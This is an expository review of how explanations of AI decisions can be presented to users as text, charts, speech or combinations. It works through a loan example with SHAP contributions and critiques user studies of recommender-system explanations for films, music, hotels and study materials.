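# Text, graphics, speech and combined formats for explaining AI decisions to end users

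## What an explanation says and the forms it can take

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) studies how to show people why an AI system produced a particular output. Banks use models to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan, hospitals use them to flag suspicious scans, and streaming services use them to pick the next film. People who receive these outputs may want a reason, and designers can provide it as written text, a chart, a marked-up image, speech, or a combination of these.

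People wanted such reasons before today's AI. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, which gave advice by chaining hand-written rules, could often print the rules behind a conclusion. *A systematic review and taxonomy of explanations in decision support* (2020), which covers 217 studies, describes research on explanations levelling off in the 1990s as expert systems declined, then growing again in the 2010s. By then, models that learn from data had made the task harder, since nobody writes their rules down and even their developers can struggle to follow them. Regulation has added to the demand. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) from a user perspective* (2022), Haque, Islam and Mikalef point to a "right to explanation" that they find in the European Union's data protection law.

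Much of the technical work concerns how to compute a reason, which is a separate problem from how to present it. Haque and colleagues reviewed 58 studies with end users and sorted what those users need from an explanation into completeness, accuracy, currency (whether the information is recent) and format. The first three needs concern explanation content, which is the information an explanation carries, and the last concerns explanation format, which is the form in which that content reaches the user.

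### One loan decision in four formats

In an invented example, a bank's model estimates the risk that a loan applicant will default, meaning fail to repay. The average estimate across all applicants is 20%, but for this applicant it is 48%. Past missed payments raise the estimate by 25 percentage points, a short time in the current job raises it by 10, and savings lower it by 7.

In writing, the explanation might read:

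> Your estimated risk of default is 48%. The average for all applicants is 20%. Your missed payments raised the estimate by 25 percentage points, your short time in your job raised it by 10, and your savings lowered it by 7.

A program can produce a text explanation from a template by filling the slots of a prewritten sentence with values from the model being explained. A language model can instead write a free-text explanation, with new wording each time.

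A bar chart of the same reasons has a horizontal axis in percent and a thin vertical line at 20 labelled "average applicant". A red bar labelled "missed payments +25" runs right from 20 to 45. Below it, a shorter red bar labelled "short employment +10" runs from 45 to 55, and below that, a blue bar labelled "savings −7" runs back from 55 to 48. A second vertical line, at 48, is labelled "your estimate".

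A telephone agent or a voice assistant could use this script:

> We estimate your risk of default at forty-eight percent. The average applicant's risk is twenty percent. Missed payments added twenty-five points, your short time in your job added ten, and your savings took off seven.

A hybrid version prints the written sentences directly under the chart, or shows the chart on a screen while a voice reads the script.

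All four versions contain the same five numbers, but each requires different work from the user. Someone looking at the chart sees at once that the bar for missed payments is two and a half times as long as the bar for short employment, whereas someone reading the sentences has to compare the numerals. But the chart's reader has to work out what the line at 20 is for and whether red is bad. A listener cannot look back, and so has to remember "forty-eight" and "twenty" while hearing the other figures.

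### Where the numbers come from

The +25, +10 and −7 are feature contributions. "Feature" is the usual word for one input to a model, and a feature contribution is a number saying how far that input moved one particular prediction, and in which direction. A widely used method for computing them is SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced. Its contributions add up:

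f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₘ

Here f(x) is the model's prediction for this applicant, φ₀ is the average prediction, and each remaining φ is one feature's contribution. The average is the starting point before anything is known about the applicant. In the loan example, 48 = 20 + 25 + 10 − 7. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy.

The individual numbers are harder to find because features interact. Suppose that knowing only about the missed payments would raise the expected prediction from 20% to 41%, or 21 points. Suppose also that knowing only about the short employment would raise it from 20% to 26%, and that then learning of the missed payments would raise it to 55%, or another 29 points. The effect of the missed payments therefore depends on which fact comes first. SHAP averages each feature's effect over every order in which the features could be added. Missed payments come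 before short employment in half of the orders and after it in the other half, so they get the average of 21 and 29, which is 25 points. Short employment likewise gets 10 points, the average of 6 and 14. Savings, in this example, lower the prediction by 7 points in every order.

Lloyd Shapley proposed the idea in game theory in 1953 as a fair way to divide winnings among players. Lundberg and Lee proved that it is the only additive division that satisfies local accuracy, gives a missing feature a contribution of zero, and never lowers a feature's contribution when the model changes so that the feature has more effect. With dozens of features there are too many orders to go through, so software usually estimates the average.

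These figures are less solid than they look, because they depend on the method and its assumptions. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey the methods that split predictions in this way and conclude that all of them rely on assumptions. One assumption is the choice of reference. If the bank compared the applicant with people whose loans it had approved, and their average risk was 12%, the contributions would have to add up to 36 points instead of 28. Methods also disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, on a scale where 1 means that two methods rank the features identically and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated.

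Contributions are not causes either. "Missed payments +25" does not mean that a clean record would cut the applicant's estimate by 25 points, much less that it would make repayment more likely. Users see these conditions in the bar chart or the sentences only if the designer adds them, which makes either one longer.

Feature contributions are only one type of content. Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *EUCA*, a toolkit for designing explanations, group the main types that non-specialists can follow into features, examples and rules, with background facts such as the model's accuracy as a supplement. For the loan, the other types might look like this:

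- A rule: "The model rates applicants with two or more missed payments and under a year in their job as high risk."
- A counterfactual, which describes a change in the input that would have changed the output: "With no missed payments, your estimate would have been 15%."
- Similar examples: "Of the ten past applicants most like you, five defaulted."

The invented counterfactual implies a drop of 33 points, while the contribution for the same feature is 25. Both can be correct because the counterfactual compares the applicant with someone who has a clean record, whereas the contribution compares the model's output with and without information about the payments.

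### Why a fair comparison holds content equal

Suppose a researcher shows one group the bar chart and another group the line "We rated you high risk mainly because of missed payments", then asks both how much short employment mattered. The chart group will do better because the text leaves out the answer, so the result doesn't show that charts are clearer than text. To compare formats, the researcher must ensure that a careful user could recover the same facts from each version.

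A chart and its written summary can easily disagree, even in worked examples by specialists. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital model that predicts whether a heart patient will return within 30 days. It proposes explaining the prediction with a bar chart of SHAP values and a one-sentence summary. The chart's top three factors are a recent emergency admission (+0.24), low sodium (+0.18) and high blood pressure (+0.15). The summary includes the first two but replaces high blood pressure with multiple prior readmissions, so a clinician who read only the summary would get a different account of the patient.

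Adding text to a chart raises the same difficulty. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people explanation charts with and without text from a language model, and found that the text raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale. The model was given context as well as the charts, so its text could have included information that the charts lacked. The study therefore can't separate the effect of having words at all from the effect of any information they added.

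Even when two formats present the same content, which one users prefer may depend on what that content is. In *Explainability for Transparent Conversational Information-Seeking* (2024), crowd workers rated the usefulness of a search assistant's answers, some of which came with explanations in text or in visual form. The two formats received similar ratings on average, but the visual form scored higher when the explanations were accurate, and the text scored higher when they contained errors. Answers with no explanation scored highest of all, which suggests that users don't always welcome explanations.

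### What "hybrid" means, and why combining formats might help or hurt

"Hybrid" has three meanings in this literature. A hybrid recommender mixes data sources. For example, a music service might combine what similar listeners play with the tempo and genre of each track. Some explanations are hybrid because they mix kinds of reason, such as "people with your taste liked this film" and "it has the same director as your favourite", and both reasons can fit in one line of plain text. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for a mixture of formats, such as text with a chart. From here on, "hybrid explanation" means an explanation that presents its content in two or more formats together.

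One argument for combining formats is that each supplies what the other lacks. Bar lengths make the loan factors easy to compare, and the sentences make clear that a longer red bar means a worse risk. A second argument comes from cognitive load theory, which the educational psychologist John Sweller developed from the 1980s onwards. Working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about, has room for only a few items, and badly arranged material wastes that room. Many psychologists also hold that people process what they see and hear through partly separate channels. If so, a chart with a spoken explanation should overload neither. Experiments with lessons have often found that learners do better when they hear the words that go with a diagram than when they read them, because their eyes can stay on the diagram. Researchers call this the modality effect.

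The same tradition also gives reasons for caution. Under the redundancy effect, repeating information in a second format lowers learning because people spend effort processing both versions and checking that they match. The standard example is a voice that reads out the text on the screen. Split attention occurs when the layout separates related information. If a chart is on one page and its key on another, the reader has to remember one while looking for the other, which is why the invented loan chart has its labels on the bars. Redundancy also depends on the reader, since a sentence that teaches a beginner how to read the chart is redundant for someone who reads such charts every day. Most of this evidence comes from students studying a lesson, whose situation is rather different from that of a loan applicant glancing at a letter.

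In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026), about two dozen people played a fast-paced game alongside an AI agent whose explanations came as either on-screen text or audio. Several players in the text group did not notice the explanations until later sessions, while everyone in the audio group heard them. The audio group scored 116.0 on average and the text group 112.9, a difference well within chance, and ratings of mental demand were almost identical. With so few players, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in scores.

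### Readers, and what researchers measure in them

Jin and colleagues divide the users of explanations into technical and non-technical users, and the non-technical users into lay users and domain experts. Technical users, or AI specialists, build or study the models. Lay users have no training in AI or in the subject of the decision. Domain experts, such as doctors or loan officers, know the subject but not necessarily AI. These labels depend more on the situation than on the person. For example, a cardiologist who applies for a loan is a lay user of the bank's model.

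People within one audience differ too, and studies commonly measure three traits. Numeracy is skill with numbers, especially percentages and risks. If an applicant's starting figure is 20%, a less numerate applicant might read "+25 points" as a rise to 25%, a quarter more, instead of 45%. Familiarity with charts is a separate skill, which researchers may test directly or ask about. Need for cognition, measured by questionnaire, is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. It could affect whether someone studies a detailed explanation or skips it.

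Much of the disagreement about formats comes from comparing studies that measured different outcomes. Preference is which format people say they like or choose. Perceived understanding is how well they say they understand, typically on a scale from 1 to 5. Measured comprehension is the share of factual questions they answer correctly, such as "Which factor lowered the estimate?" Dhar and colleagues describe an illusion of understanding, in which people believe they have grasped an explanation when their picture of the system is incomplete. Truss and colleagues collected ratings of understanding but asked no comprehension questions, so their result does not show whether the added text made people better informed or only more confident.

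Trust is a person's willingness to believe or depend on the system, and more trust is better only if the system is reliable enough to justify it. Studies of decisions therefore measure decision accuracy, the share of final decisions that are right, and over-reliance, which means accepting the AI's output when it is wrong. If the bank's records list a bill as missed when the applicant had paid it, a useful explanation helps the applicant spot the mistake and object, even though this lowers trust in that estimate. A smoother explanation might get higher ratings but leave the error unnoticed. Truss and colleagues describe the goal as appropriate reliance: accepting accurate advice and rejecting incorrect advice.

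Researchers still evaluate explanations mostly with questionnaires. Zhang and colleagues found 126 measurements of explanation quality in the studies they surveyed, and 113 of them belong to categories that rely mainly on self-report, such as usefulness, satisfaction and ease of reading. The other 13 came from records of behaviour such as clicks and viewing time. Their count covers judgements of the explanation itself more fully than its effects on decisions, so it understates how often researchers test decision accuracy. Only four of the 126 measurements concerned format itself.

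### Which formats researchers build, and which they recommend

The survey by Zhang and colleagues is also the best recent guide to which formats researchers show users. It covers 100 papers, reporting 121 user studies, from a literature search that ended in February 2024. Of those papers, 85 describe the design of their explanations. Text and graphics are the most common formats, and a "considerable number" of papers combine formats, most often graphics with text. The survey gives no totals for text, graphics or combinations, but it counts only three studies that used video and one paper that used speech, through smart glasses. The format often depends on the device. Dashboards relied mainly on graphics with some text, while chatbots and pop-up messages used text alone.

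Speech was also scarce in earlier work. The review of 217 studies, which covers literature up to around 2016, found that natural language was by far the most common format and that visualisations were common, but it recorded one system with voice output. Some recent work on voice involves no human listeners. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Comparing Voice and Text Explainability* (2026), for example, compares the two formats by simulation. Conclusions about text and charts therefore rest on far more data from people than conclusions about speech.

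Even for text and charts, the studies are often small and include little information about their participants. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, 81 of the 121 studies had fewer than 100 participants, and only 34 reported what the participants knew about AI. Without this information, it is hard to match formats to audiences.

Designers have proposed such matches anyway. Dhar and colleagues sort the people around an AI system into developers, validators (auditors and compliance officers), operators (doctors or bankers who use the output) and subjects (the patients or customers whom the output affects). They then assign formats to these groups:

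| Format | Typical examples | Best-fit groups, according to Dhar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | Confidence scores, SHAP values | Developers |
| Visual | Plots, heat maps, dashboards | Developers, validators, operators |
| Textual | Written reasons, rules, counterfactuals | Validators, operators, subjects |
| Interactive | Tools for trying out different inputs | Operators, subjects |

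The table is design advice that Dhar and colleagues based on earlier literature. They did not test the pairings on users, so a hospital that relied on the table to give patients text and keep charts for doctors would be acting on a hypothesis. Their discussion also differs from the table. They call visual explanations especially powerful for operators and subjects, but the table leaves subjects out of the visual row. They recommend interactive tools for developers, validators and skilled operators, but the table lists those tools for operators and subjects.

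## Music and film recommendations

A recommender system predicts which films, songs, hotels or people a user will like and puts them at the top of a list. Researchers have studied different ways of explaining these suggestions since 2000, and several experiments compared text directly with charts. The stakes are low, which may be why researchers mostly asked whether an explanation made people want the item, and seldom whether people understood the explanation.

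### Twenty-one ways to explain a film

MovieLens, a film-rating website run by researchers at the University of Minnesota, used collaborative filtering. This method looks for users whose past ratings resemble a person's own, known as neighbours, and recommends films that those neighbours liked. Jonathan Herlocker, Joseph Konstan and John Riedl, in *Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations* (2000), asked 78 MovieLens users to imagine that they had a free evening and that the site had recommended a film. The users went through 21 explanations and rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they would be to see the film. These are some of the averages:

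| Explanation | Likelihood of seeing the film (1–7) |
|---|---|
| Bar chart of neighbours' ratings, with the good ratings grouped together and the bad ones likewise | 5.25 |
| Sentence stating how often the site had predicted this user's ratings correctly | 5.19 |
| Table of neighbours' ratings | 4.97 |
| No explanation (two versions) | 4.53 and 4.51 |
| Chart of neighbours' ratings and of how similar each neighbour was to the user | 4.36 |
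| The film's average rating among all users | 3.94 |

Three of these rows show neighbours' ratings. Simple bars scored 0.28 points higher on average than a table, whereas the chart that also plotted similarity scored 0.89 points lower than the simple bars and slightly lower than no explanation at all. The difficulty of reading the chart therefore mattered more than whether the ratings appeared as bars or numerals. The sentence about past accuracy scored nearly the same as the best chart, but it gave a different reason for the recommendation, so the effects of format and content can't be separated in that comparison.

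All of these numbers measure participants' intention to see a film, because the experiment did not include seeing one. Herlocker and his co-authors ran a second experiment to test whether explanations helped users choose better films, but the results were inconclusive.

### Persuading users and informing them

Balog and Radlinski (2020) list seven goals that an explanation can serve. Two are easy to confuse: persuasiveness, which means convincing users to try or buy the item, and effectiveness, which means helping them make good decisions. The same explanation can achieve both for a film the user would enjoy, but an effective explanation discourages them from watching a film they would dislike.

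*Explaining Recommendations: Satisfaction vs. Promotion* (Mustafa Bilgic and Raymond Mooney, 2005) tests whether an explanation helps users judge an item accurately or merely promotes it. A user rates an item after seeing only the explanation (r), then again after trying it or learning much more about it (r′). The difference, r − r′, measures how far the explanation misled the user. If someone expects a film to deserve 4.5 stars and later gives it 3, the explanation oversold the film by 1.5 stars. A difference near zero means the explanation was effective.

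Bilgic and Mooney tested book recommendations and found that a chart of neighbours' ratings, the kind of display that had done best in a 2000 comparison, led people to overrate the books. Keywords taken from a book's description gave them a more accurate idea of it. The chart misleads because collaborative filtering recommends only items that the neighbours rated highly, so nearly every chart shows many high ratings, even for books the reader won't like.

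Researchers then looked for displays that described the film itself. *Understanding recommendations by reading the clouds* (Gedikli, Ge and Jannach, 2011) tested tag clouds, which are clusters of words that users have attached to a film, with the more important words in larger type. A personalised version also used colour to mark words that the user tended to like or dislike in other films. The clouds helped users judge films faster and more accurately than a list of keywords did.

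The same three researchers tested ten types of explanation on about 100 people in *How Should I Explain?* (2014). The tag clouds scored highest on satisfaction and on perceived transparency, meaning how well people felt they could see why the system had chosen a film, but they took more effort to read. *A systematic review and taxonomy of explanations in decision support*, which Jannach co-wrote, breaks the results down by goal. Colouring the words in the clouds to match the user's tastes raised perceived transparency and modestly raised satisfaction, but it made users slower and their first ratings less accurate.

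A tag cloud is also hard to classify because it is made of words but uses size and colour like a chart. It describes the film, whereas a ratings chart describes other viewers, so its success may come from its content.

*Fuzzy synthetic method for evaluating explanations in recommender systems* (2024) repeated the two-rating test, using 147 responses to an online questionnaire about films. Explanations that gave an average rating took people 4.78 seconds to judge and inflated their expectations by 0.30 points on a five-point scale. Explanations based on a film's content took 5.37 seconds and produced an average difference of −0.02. An average near zero doesn't mean that individual users' expectations were accurate, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out.

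### A recommender that can give several reasons

The explanations in the experiments above usually gave one reason each. Modern recommenders draw on several kinds of evidence, so designers have more to explain and more ways to present it. Pigi Kouki and her colleagues studied this problem with HyPER, a recommender whose reasoning a program can translate into sentences.

HyPER represents each kind of evidence as an if-then rule. Under one rule, if two listeners have similar tastes and one of them listens to an artist, the other will too. Other rules cover friends, similar artists, shared tags such as "rock", and general popularity. Each rule has a weight that reflects its importance.

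To recommend music to a listener called Jen, the program fills in the rules with real names. For example, Jen's tastes resemble Aren's and Aren listens to U2, so Jen should listen to U2. The program then calculates a score between 0 and 1 for each artist. A filled-in rule adds a penalty when the score is lower than the rule implies. Suppose the rule about Aren has a weight of 2 and implies a score of 1 for U2. If the program tries a score of 0.7, the penalty in the simplest version of the calculation is 2 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.6. Another rule sets the default that Jen does not listen to an artist, which pulls every score towards 0 unless other evidence raises it. The program chooses the set of scores with the smallest total penalty and recommends the highest-scoring artists.

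The music recommender calculates scores for many listeners together, so strong evidence that one listener likes an artist also raises that artist's score for similar listeners, as Kouki et al. (2019) explain in the longer journal version of the music study. A template turns each filled-in rule behind a recommendation into a sentence that gives a reason for it. Kouki and her colleagues call this mix of reasons "hybrid".

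### Charts did well in 2017 and text won in 2019

In their first experiment, reported in *User Preferences for Hybrid Explanations* (2017), Kouki, Schaffer and colleagues showed 200 online workers 13 mock-up screens that recommended a restaurant called Crudo to a fictitious woman called Mary. One screen gave no explanation, seven used plain English, one used the recommender's logical notation, and four used graphics: a Venn diagram, concentric circles, and two layouts with columns joined by lines. Participants rated how clear the recommendation process was, how much they would enjoy such a system, and how convincing the recommendation was. The researchers combined these ratings into one score.

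The Venn diagram scored significantly higher than every other graphic and five of the seven English versions. All the English versions beat the screen with no explanation, and they did not differ significantly from one another. The logical notation did worse than plain English. The Venn diagram was the only one of the four charts to beat text, but it becomes hard to draw with more than three sources of evidence.

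Two years later, the team replaced Mary with the participants themselves. For *Personalized Explanations for Hybrid Recommender Systems*, Kouki, Schaffer and colleagues (2019) recruited members of Last.fm, a website that records what its members listen to, and generated real recommendations from their listening histories. After removing 14 careless respondents, the researchers had 198 participants, who each saw one recommended artist explained in four ways, in random order.

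The system might recommend Deep Purple to a listener whose profile included Alice Cooper, Dio and AC/DC. The text version gave three reasons: people who listen to Alice Cooper also listen to Deep Purple, the band has 20 million listeners on Last.fm, and it resembles all three artists in the profile. The Venn diagram placed artists' names in three overlapping circles, one for each kind of reason. A tree diagram, which the researchers call a cluster dendrogram, branched from Deep Purple to the three reasons and then to the evidence for each. The last version was the same tree with its branches hidden until the user clicked to reveal them.

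Participants found text more convincing than each of the three graphics (p < 0.001). Hiding the tree's branches behind clicks made no significant difference to how convincing they found it. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 97 papers with user studies, reports that interactivity generally has positive effects, but opening and closing branches is a rather limited form of interaction that doesn't let listeners correct the system or ask what would change the recommendation.

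People who said they often worked with charts rated the Venn diagram higher than other participants did, but the statistical model did not predict that they would prefer it to text. In 2017, familiarity with charts was associated with higher scores for 12 of the 13 screens, including the one with no explanation, so that questionnaire may partly measure a general tendency to give high ratings.

### Why the two results differ

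Kouki and colleagues suggest that personal relevance explains the change. Someone judging a made-up restaurant for Mary has only the display to consider, while someone judging a real recommendation wants to know whether the artist is any good and may find that a diagram gets in the way. This is plausible, but no experiment has compared the same displays with and without personal recommendations, and the two studies differ in several other ways.

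The two studies measured different things. The 2017 score combined clarity, enjoyment and persuasiveness, while the 2019 comparison of formats used only agreement that the explanation was convincing. Someone could enjoy a diagram without finding it convincing. One study also concerned restaurants and the other music.

The content also differed between formats. In 2017, the Venn diagram had a circle for the highest-rated restaurants, and participants ranked a high average rating as the most important reason. The five English versions that did worse than the diagram contained little summary information of this kind, while the two that did about as well contained more. In 2019, by contrast, the text gave Deep Purple's listener numbers and the Venn diagram left them out. The missing numbers can't fully explain the result, since the tree diagram included them and still did worse than the text.

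The later paper also understates the reversal. It reports that the Venn diagram had not differed significantly from a variety of text explanations, but in the original analysis the diagram had beaten five of the seven. The 2019 result is still the better guide for a music service, because real listeners judged real suggestions. It supports text as a default for persuading people. Kouki and colleagues go further and conclude that text would satisfy "nearly every consumer" when recommendations are static. That is a broad conclusion to draw from a study that used one artist per person and asked how convincing each display was.

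### How many reasons, and for which listeners

The same 198 people said they found reasons about the music most persuasive, such as "this artist resembles one in your profile". They found reasons about other people, whether friends or strangers with similar tastes, less persuasive. In the 2017 ranking, however, friends and similar users were among the favourites. Perhaps a real listener can check a claim about a familiar artist but not one about an unknown person with similar tastes.

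To find out how many reasons people wanted, the researchers showed participants all the available reasons for recommending another artist and let them rank only those that interested them. Almost 40% ranked none. The others ranked 4.32 on average, and the average for the whole group was 2.61. Kouki and colleagues recommend showing three or four, but the evidence for that number is rather weak. Participants who ranked nothing may have wanted no explanation or may have skipped a tedious task, as the researchers partly acknowledge, and those who ranked any reasons wanted slightly more than four. The team also tested the average against a maximum of seven reasons, although this recommendation had only 6.3 on average.

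Personality had small effects. Kouki and colleagues asked participants to rate themselves on ten descriptions, such as "calm, emotionally stable", and tested each one against seven kinds of reason, correcting for the chance that some of the 70 tests would succeed by luck. Calm people found popularity more persuasive than others did, and anxious people responded more to reasons of the form "people who listen to this artist also listen to that one". People open to new experiences ranked more reasons, and dependable people ranked fewer. How well the recommendation matched the listener's taste had about twice the effect of any personality trait, and the researchers doubt that adjusting the number of reasons to personality is worthwhile. They did not test whether personality affects the choice between text and graphics.

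Need for cognition may matter more for whether to explain at all. For *To Explain or Not to Explain*, Millecamp, Htun and colleagues (2019) built a music recommender on Spotify's data and had each participant use it both with and without explanations. Explanations most helped listeners with a low need for cognition, but could make those with a high need less confident in their choices.

It is surprising that explanations lowered the confidence of people who enjoy thinking, since a designer might expect them to get more out of extra information. They may already work out for themselves why a song suits them, so that an explanation gives them grounds for doubt, while others may be glad to have the work done for them. The loss of confidence need not be harmful, because a listener who notices that the system picked a song for a poor reason should be less confident. The experiment varied whether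 an explanation appeared, not its format, so it doesn't support giving text to one group and charts to the other.

### Hotels and people, with display style varied

*Argumentative explanations for recommendations* (Hernandez-Bocanegra and Ziegler, 2020) tested explanations that summarised previous guests' comments on each hotel's room, price, facilities, location and staff. Some participants saw the number of comments and the percentages of positive and negative ones as bar charts, and others saw them as text in a table. This is the fairest comparison of formats among these studies because both versions carried the same information, unlike the Venn diagram and sentences in the music study. The 150 participants looked through five hotels, chose one, and rated the explanations and the system on scales from 1 to 5.

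| Rating | Text in a table | Bar charts |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation quality | 3.83 | 3.86 |
| Transparency | 3.80 | 3.78 |
| Effectiveness | 3.88 | 3.75 |
| Efficiency | 3.96 | 3.89 |
| Trust | 3.75 | 3.89 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Each person saw only one format, so with about 75 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a difference of up to roughly a third of a point. But the results make a large general advantage for either format unlikely. Hernandez-Bocanegra and Ziegler had expected people familiar with charts to prefer the bars, as the music study had suggested, but did not find this. People who described themselves as rational decision-makers seemed to find the charts somewhat more helpful, although this could also be due to chance (p = 0.09).

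Two features of the design limit the comparison. A table of percentages is only loosely text, and people might respond differently to full sentences. The participants were also pretending to be business travellers with preferences the researchers had assigned, much as people in the restaurant study judged recommendations for Mary.

The "effectiveness" row also deserves some caution, because it records only whether people felt that the system helped them choose well. The researchers could not check whether the hotel would have suited them.

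Chun-Hua Tsai and Peter Brusilovsky came closer to testing what people could do with an explanation. Their system recommends other researchers whom a conference visitor might want to meet, based on similarities such as related publications. In *Evaluating Visual Explanations for Similarity-Based Recommendations* (2019), they first had 15 people sort and discuss possible displays to find out which they preferred, then had 18 people do tasks with six of the displays. The preferred displays did not reliably produce the best performance. The groups were too small to rank individual displays with confidence, but the experiment is valuable because it measured preference and performance separately, which the music and hotel studies did not.

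### Film explanations from language models

Until recently, researchers wrote the sentences in these experiments themselves or generated them from templates. Language models now make it easy to write a different paragraph for every user and film, and the first experiments with them test what that paragraph should contain.

In a 2025 online experiment, 759 people in the United States received film recommendations that OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo had generated from their viewing history. One group saw no explanations, another saw generic ones, and a third saw explanations that referred to films they had already watched. The references to past viewing made people feel better informed and more inclined to watch the recommended films. The explanations did little to meet people's emotional or practical needs. In follow-up interviews with 30 participants, some said that references to their past choices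 built trust but that the model sometimes overused them. As in the 2000 MovieLens experiment, the researchers measured people's intention to watch the films, not their ratings after seeing them.

Adding a personal reference or mentioning a film's faults changes an explanation's content as well as its wording. *Tell Me the Good Stuff* (2025) compared explanations that gave only a film's attractions with explanations that also gave a drawback. ChatGPT drafted them and the researchers edited them by hand. One explanation for *Interstellar*, for example, listed three positive features. The 129 participants rated the purely positive versions higher for satisfaction, trust, transparency and effectiveness.

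The result for effectiveness is odd if effectiveness means helping people make good decisions, because drawbacks can help too. Someone who can't bear long films would choose better after reading that *Interstellar* lasts nearly three hours. But the researchers measured effectiveness by asking people whether they agreed with a statement, and participants may have agreed more readily when the explanation was pleasant. Many of them probably knew these popular films already and so had little to learn from a drawback. The experiment shows that people like pleasant explanations, but not whether such explanations help them pick a film.

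### Wanting an item and enjoying it

Questionnaires do not separate the goals of an explanation well, because people who like an explanation tend to rate it highly on everything. In the hotel study, ratings of trust correlated at 0.67 with ratings of effectiveness and at 0.66 with ratings of explanation quality (1 would be a perfect correlation). Balog and Radlinski also found that their seven goals were not independent. A designer therefore learns less from adding rating scales than it might seem. Asking listeners which artists in their profile led to a recommendation would better test whether they understand it, but the music study included no such question.

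Comprehension tests are common elsewhere in research on explanations. In the survey by Rong and colleagues, 25 papers tested comprehension, for example by asking people to predict what the model would do, and 22 measured perceived understanding. Explanations generally raised perceived understanding, but their effects on tested understanding were mixed. The film and music experiments do not rule out a similar gap between perceived and tested understanding.

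Sharma and Cosley (2013) tested the gap between wanting and enjoying more directly in *Do Social Explanations Work?* They recommended musical artists to 237 people, with messages about which of their friends, or how many other people, liked each artist. Participants rated how likely they were to check out the artist. After a substantial delay, intended to stop them from repeating their first answer, they listened to several songs and rated the artist again. The messages somewhat influenced the first rating, but that rating correlated only weakly with how much people liked the music once they heard it.

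The 2019 music study could not have detected this problem. Its participants rated the novelty of the recommended artists at only 2.1 out of 7, so most of them already knew whether they liked the music. An explanation matters more when the artist is new, and the listener then has no experience of the music to weigh against a convincing sentence. A streaming service that chose its format by counting clicks on "play" could end up with the one that best persuades people to start songs they switch off after a minute.

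## Study materials recommended to students

A student who asks for help with a concept doesn't understand it yet, so they may not notice that a recommended video covers something else. Someone who has picked a dull film, by contrast, usually finds out within minutes.

*Visual or Textual* (Ain, Chatti and colleagues, 2026) compares graphical and textual explanations in CourseMapper, a learning platform that recommends YouTube videos and Wikipedia articles. The researchers also measured ten traits of each participant, including personality and familiarity with charts, to see whether different people need different formats.

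### From unclear concepts to percentages

While reading course material, a CourseMapper user marks the concepts they did not understand. The system extracts keyphrases from the description of each video or article and calculates how similar these are to the marked concepts. Its measure, cosine similarity, treats each piece of text as a list of numbers:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The two lists are a and b. The top of the fraction multiplies the numbers in the same position in each list and adds up the results. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the lists, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For example, if the concept "gradient descent" were (3, 4) and the keyphrase "learning rate" were (4, 3), the top would be 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24, both lengths would be 5, and the similarity would be 24/25, or 96%. Real systems use lists with many more numbers.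 A high percentage means that the two phrases have similar lists, but it doesn't guarantee that the video teaches the concept well.

CourseMapper presents these scores in two ways:

| Information | Graphic version | Text version |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts the learner marked | Coloured labels above the recommendations | A template sentence that lists them |
| Match between the video and each concept | A colour band beside the video | Percentages behind a "Show Similarity" button |
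| Keyphrases in the description | Each in the colour of its closest concept | Each in bold |
| A keyphrase's three closest concepts | Bar chart, after a click | Percentages, after a click |
| All keyphrases, each with up to five concepts | Word cloud; pointing at a phrase brings up its bars | A list of every phrase with all its percentages |

Ain and colleagues adapted the graphics from designs they had already tested on users of an earlier system. They then translated the content into text, using templates so that both versions would contain the same information.

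### What participants rated and what they told the interviewers

The researchers recruited the 54 participants, aged 19 to 60 with an average age of 29, through universities and academic networks in Germany, Pakistan and Iran. Each had a one-to-one video call of about an hour. They chose a course, marked unclear concepts in a document and received video recommendations. They then explored the explanations in one format while thinking aloud, filled in a questionnaire, and did the same with the other format. The order of the formats was random and made no significant difference.

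Because everyone rated both formats, generous and harsh raters cancel out. The experiment could therefore detect smaller differences than the hotel study, where each person saw only one format. At the end, the researchers also asked which format gave participants a stronger sense of each quality:

| Quality | Text rating | Graphics rating | p-value | Chose graphics | Chose text | Saw no difference |
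|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control (1–5) | 3.85 | 3.98 | 0.378 | 31 | 11 | 12 |
| Transparency (1–5) | 3.85 | 3.94 | 0.426 | 32 | 11 | 11 |
| Trust (1–7) | 5.28 | 5.64 | 0.007 | 23 | 11 | 18 |
| Satisfaction (1–5) | 4.01 | 4.21 | 0.014 | 45 | 8 | – |

Graphics scored significantly higher on trust and satisfaction, by about 5 or 6% of the length of each scale. Overall preferences were far more lopsided, with 46 people preferring graphics, six preferring text and two wanting a combination. Many liked the consistent colours or found the graphics quicker to take in.

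The ratings and the interviews differed on where graphics helped. In the ratings, the difference between graphics and text was clearest for trust, yet fewer people chose graphics for trust than for any other quality. For transparency, 32 people chose graphics although the ratings barely differed. A direct question may push people to choose a format even when they see little difference. Many resisted choosing one for trust, and some pointed out that trust depends on the quality of the recommendations, which the format does not change. One participant found the graphics clearer but trusted the text more, because with words "you don't have to guess the meaning of a visualization".

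The control rating is the weakest of the four measures. It comes from a single question about control over the level of detail in the explanations, so it doesn't show whether people felt able to steer the recommendations.

### Equal content in unequal designs

Both versions give access to the same scores. The graphics show immediately how well a video matches each concept, while the text shows this only after the user presses a button. For the detailed scores, the word cloud brings up a few bars at a time, whereas the text lists everything together. For a video with 15 keyphrases, each with its relevance to the video and its similarity to five concepts, the text would show 90 percentages at once.

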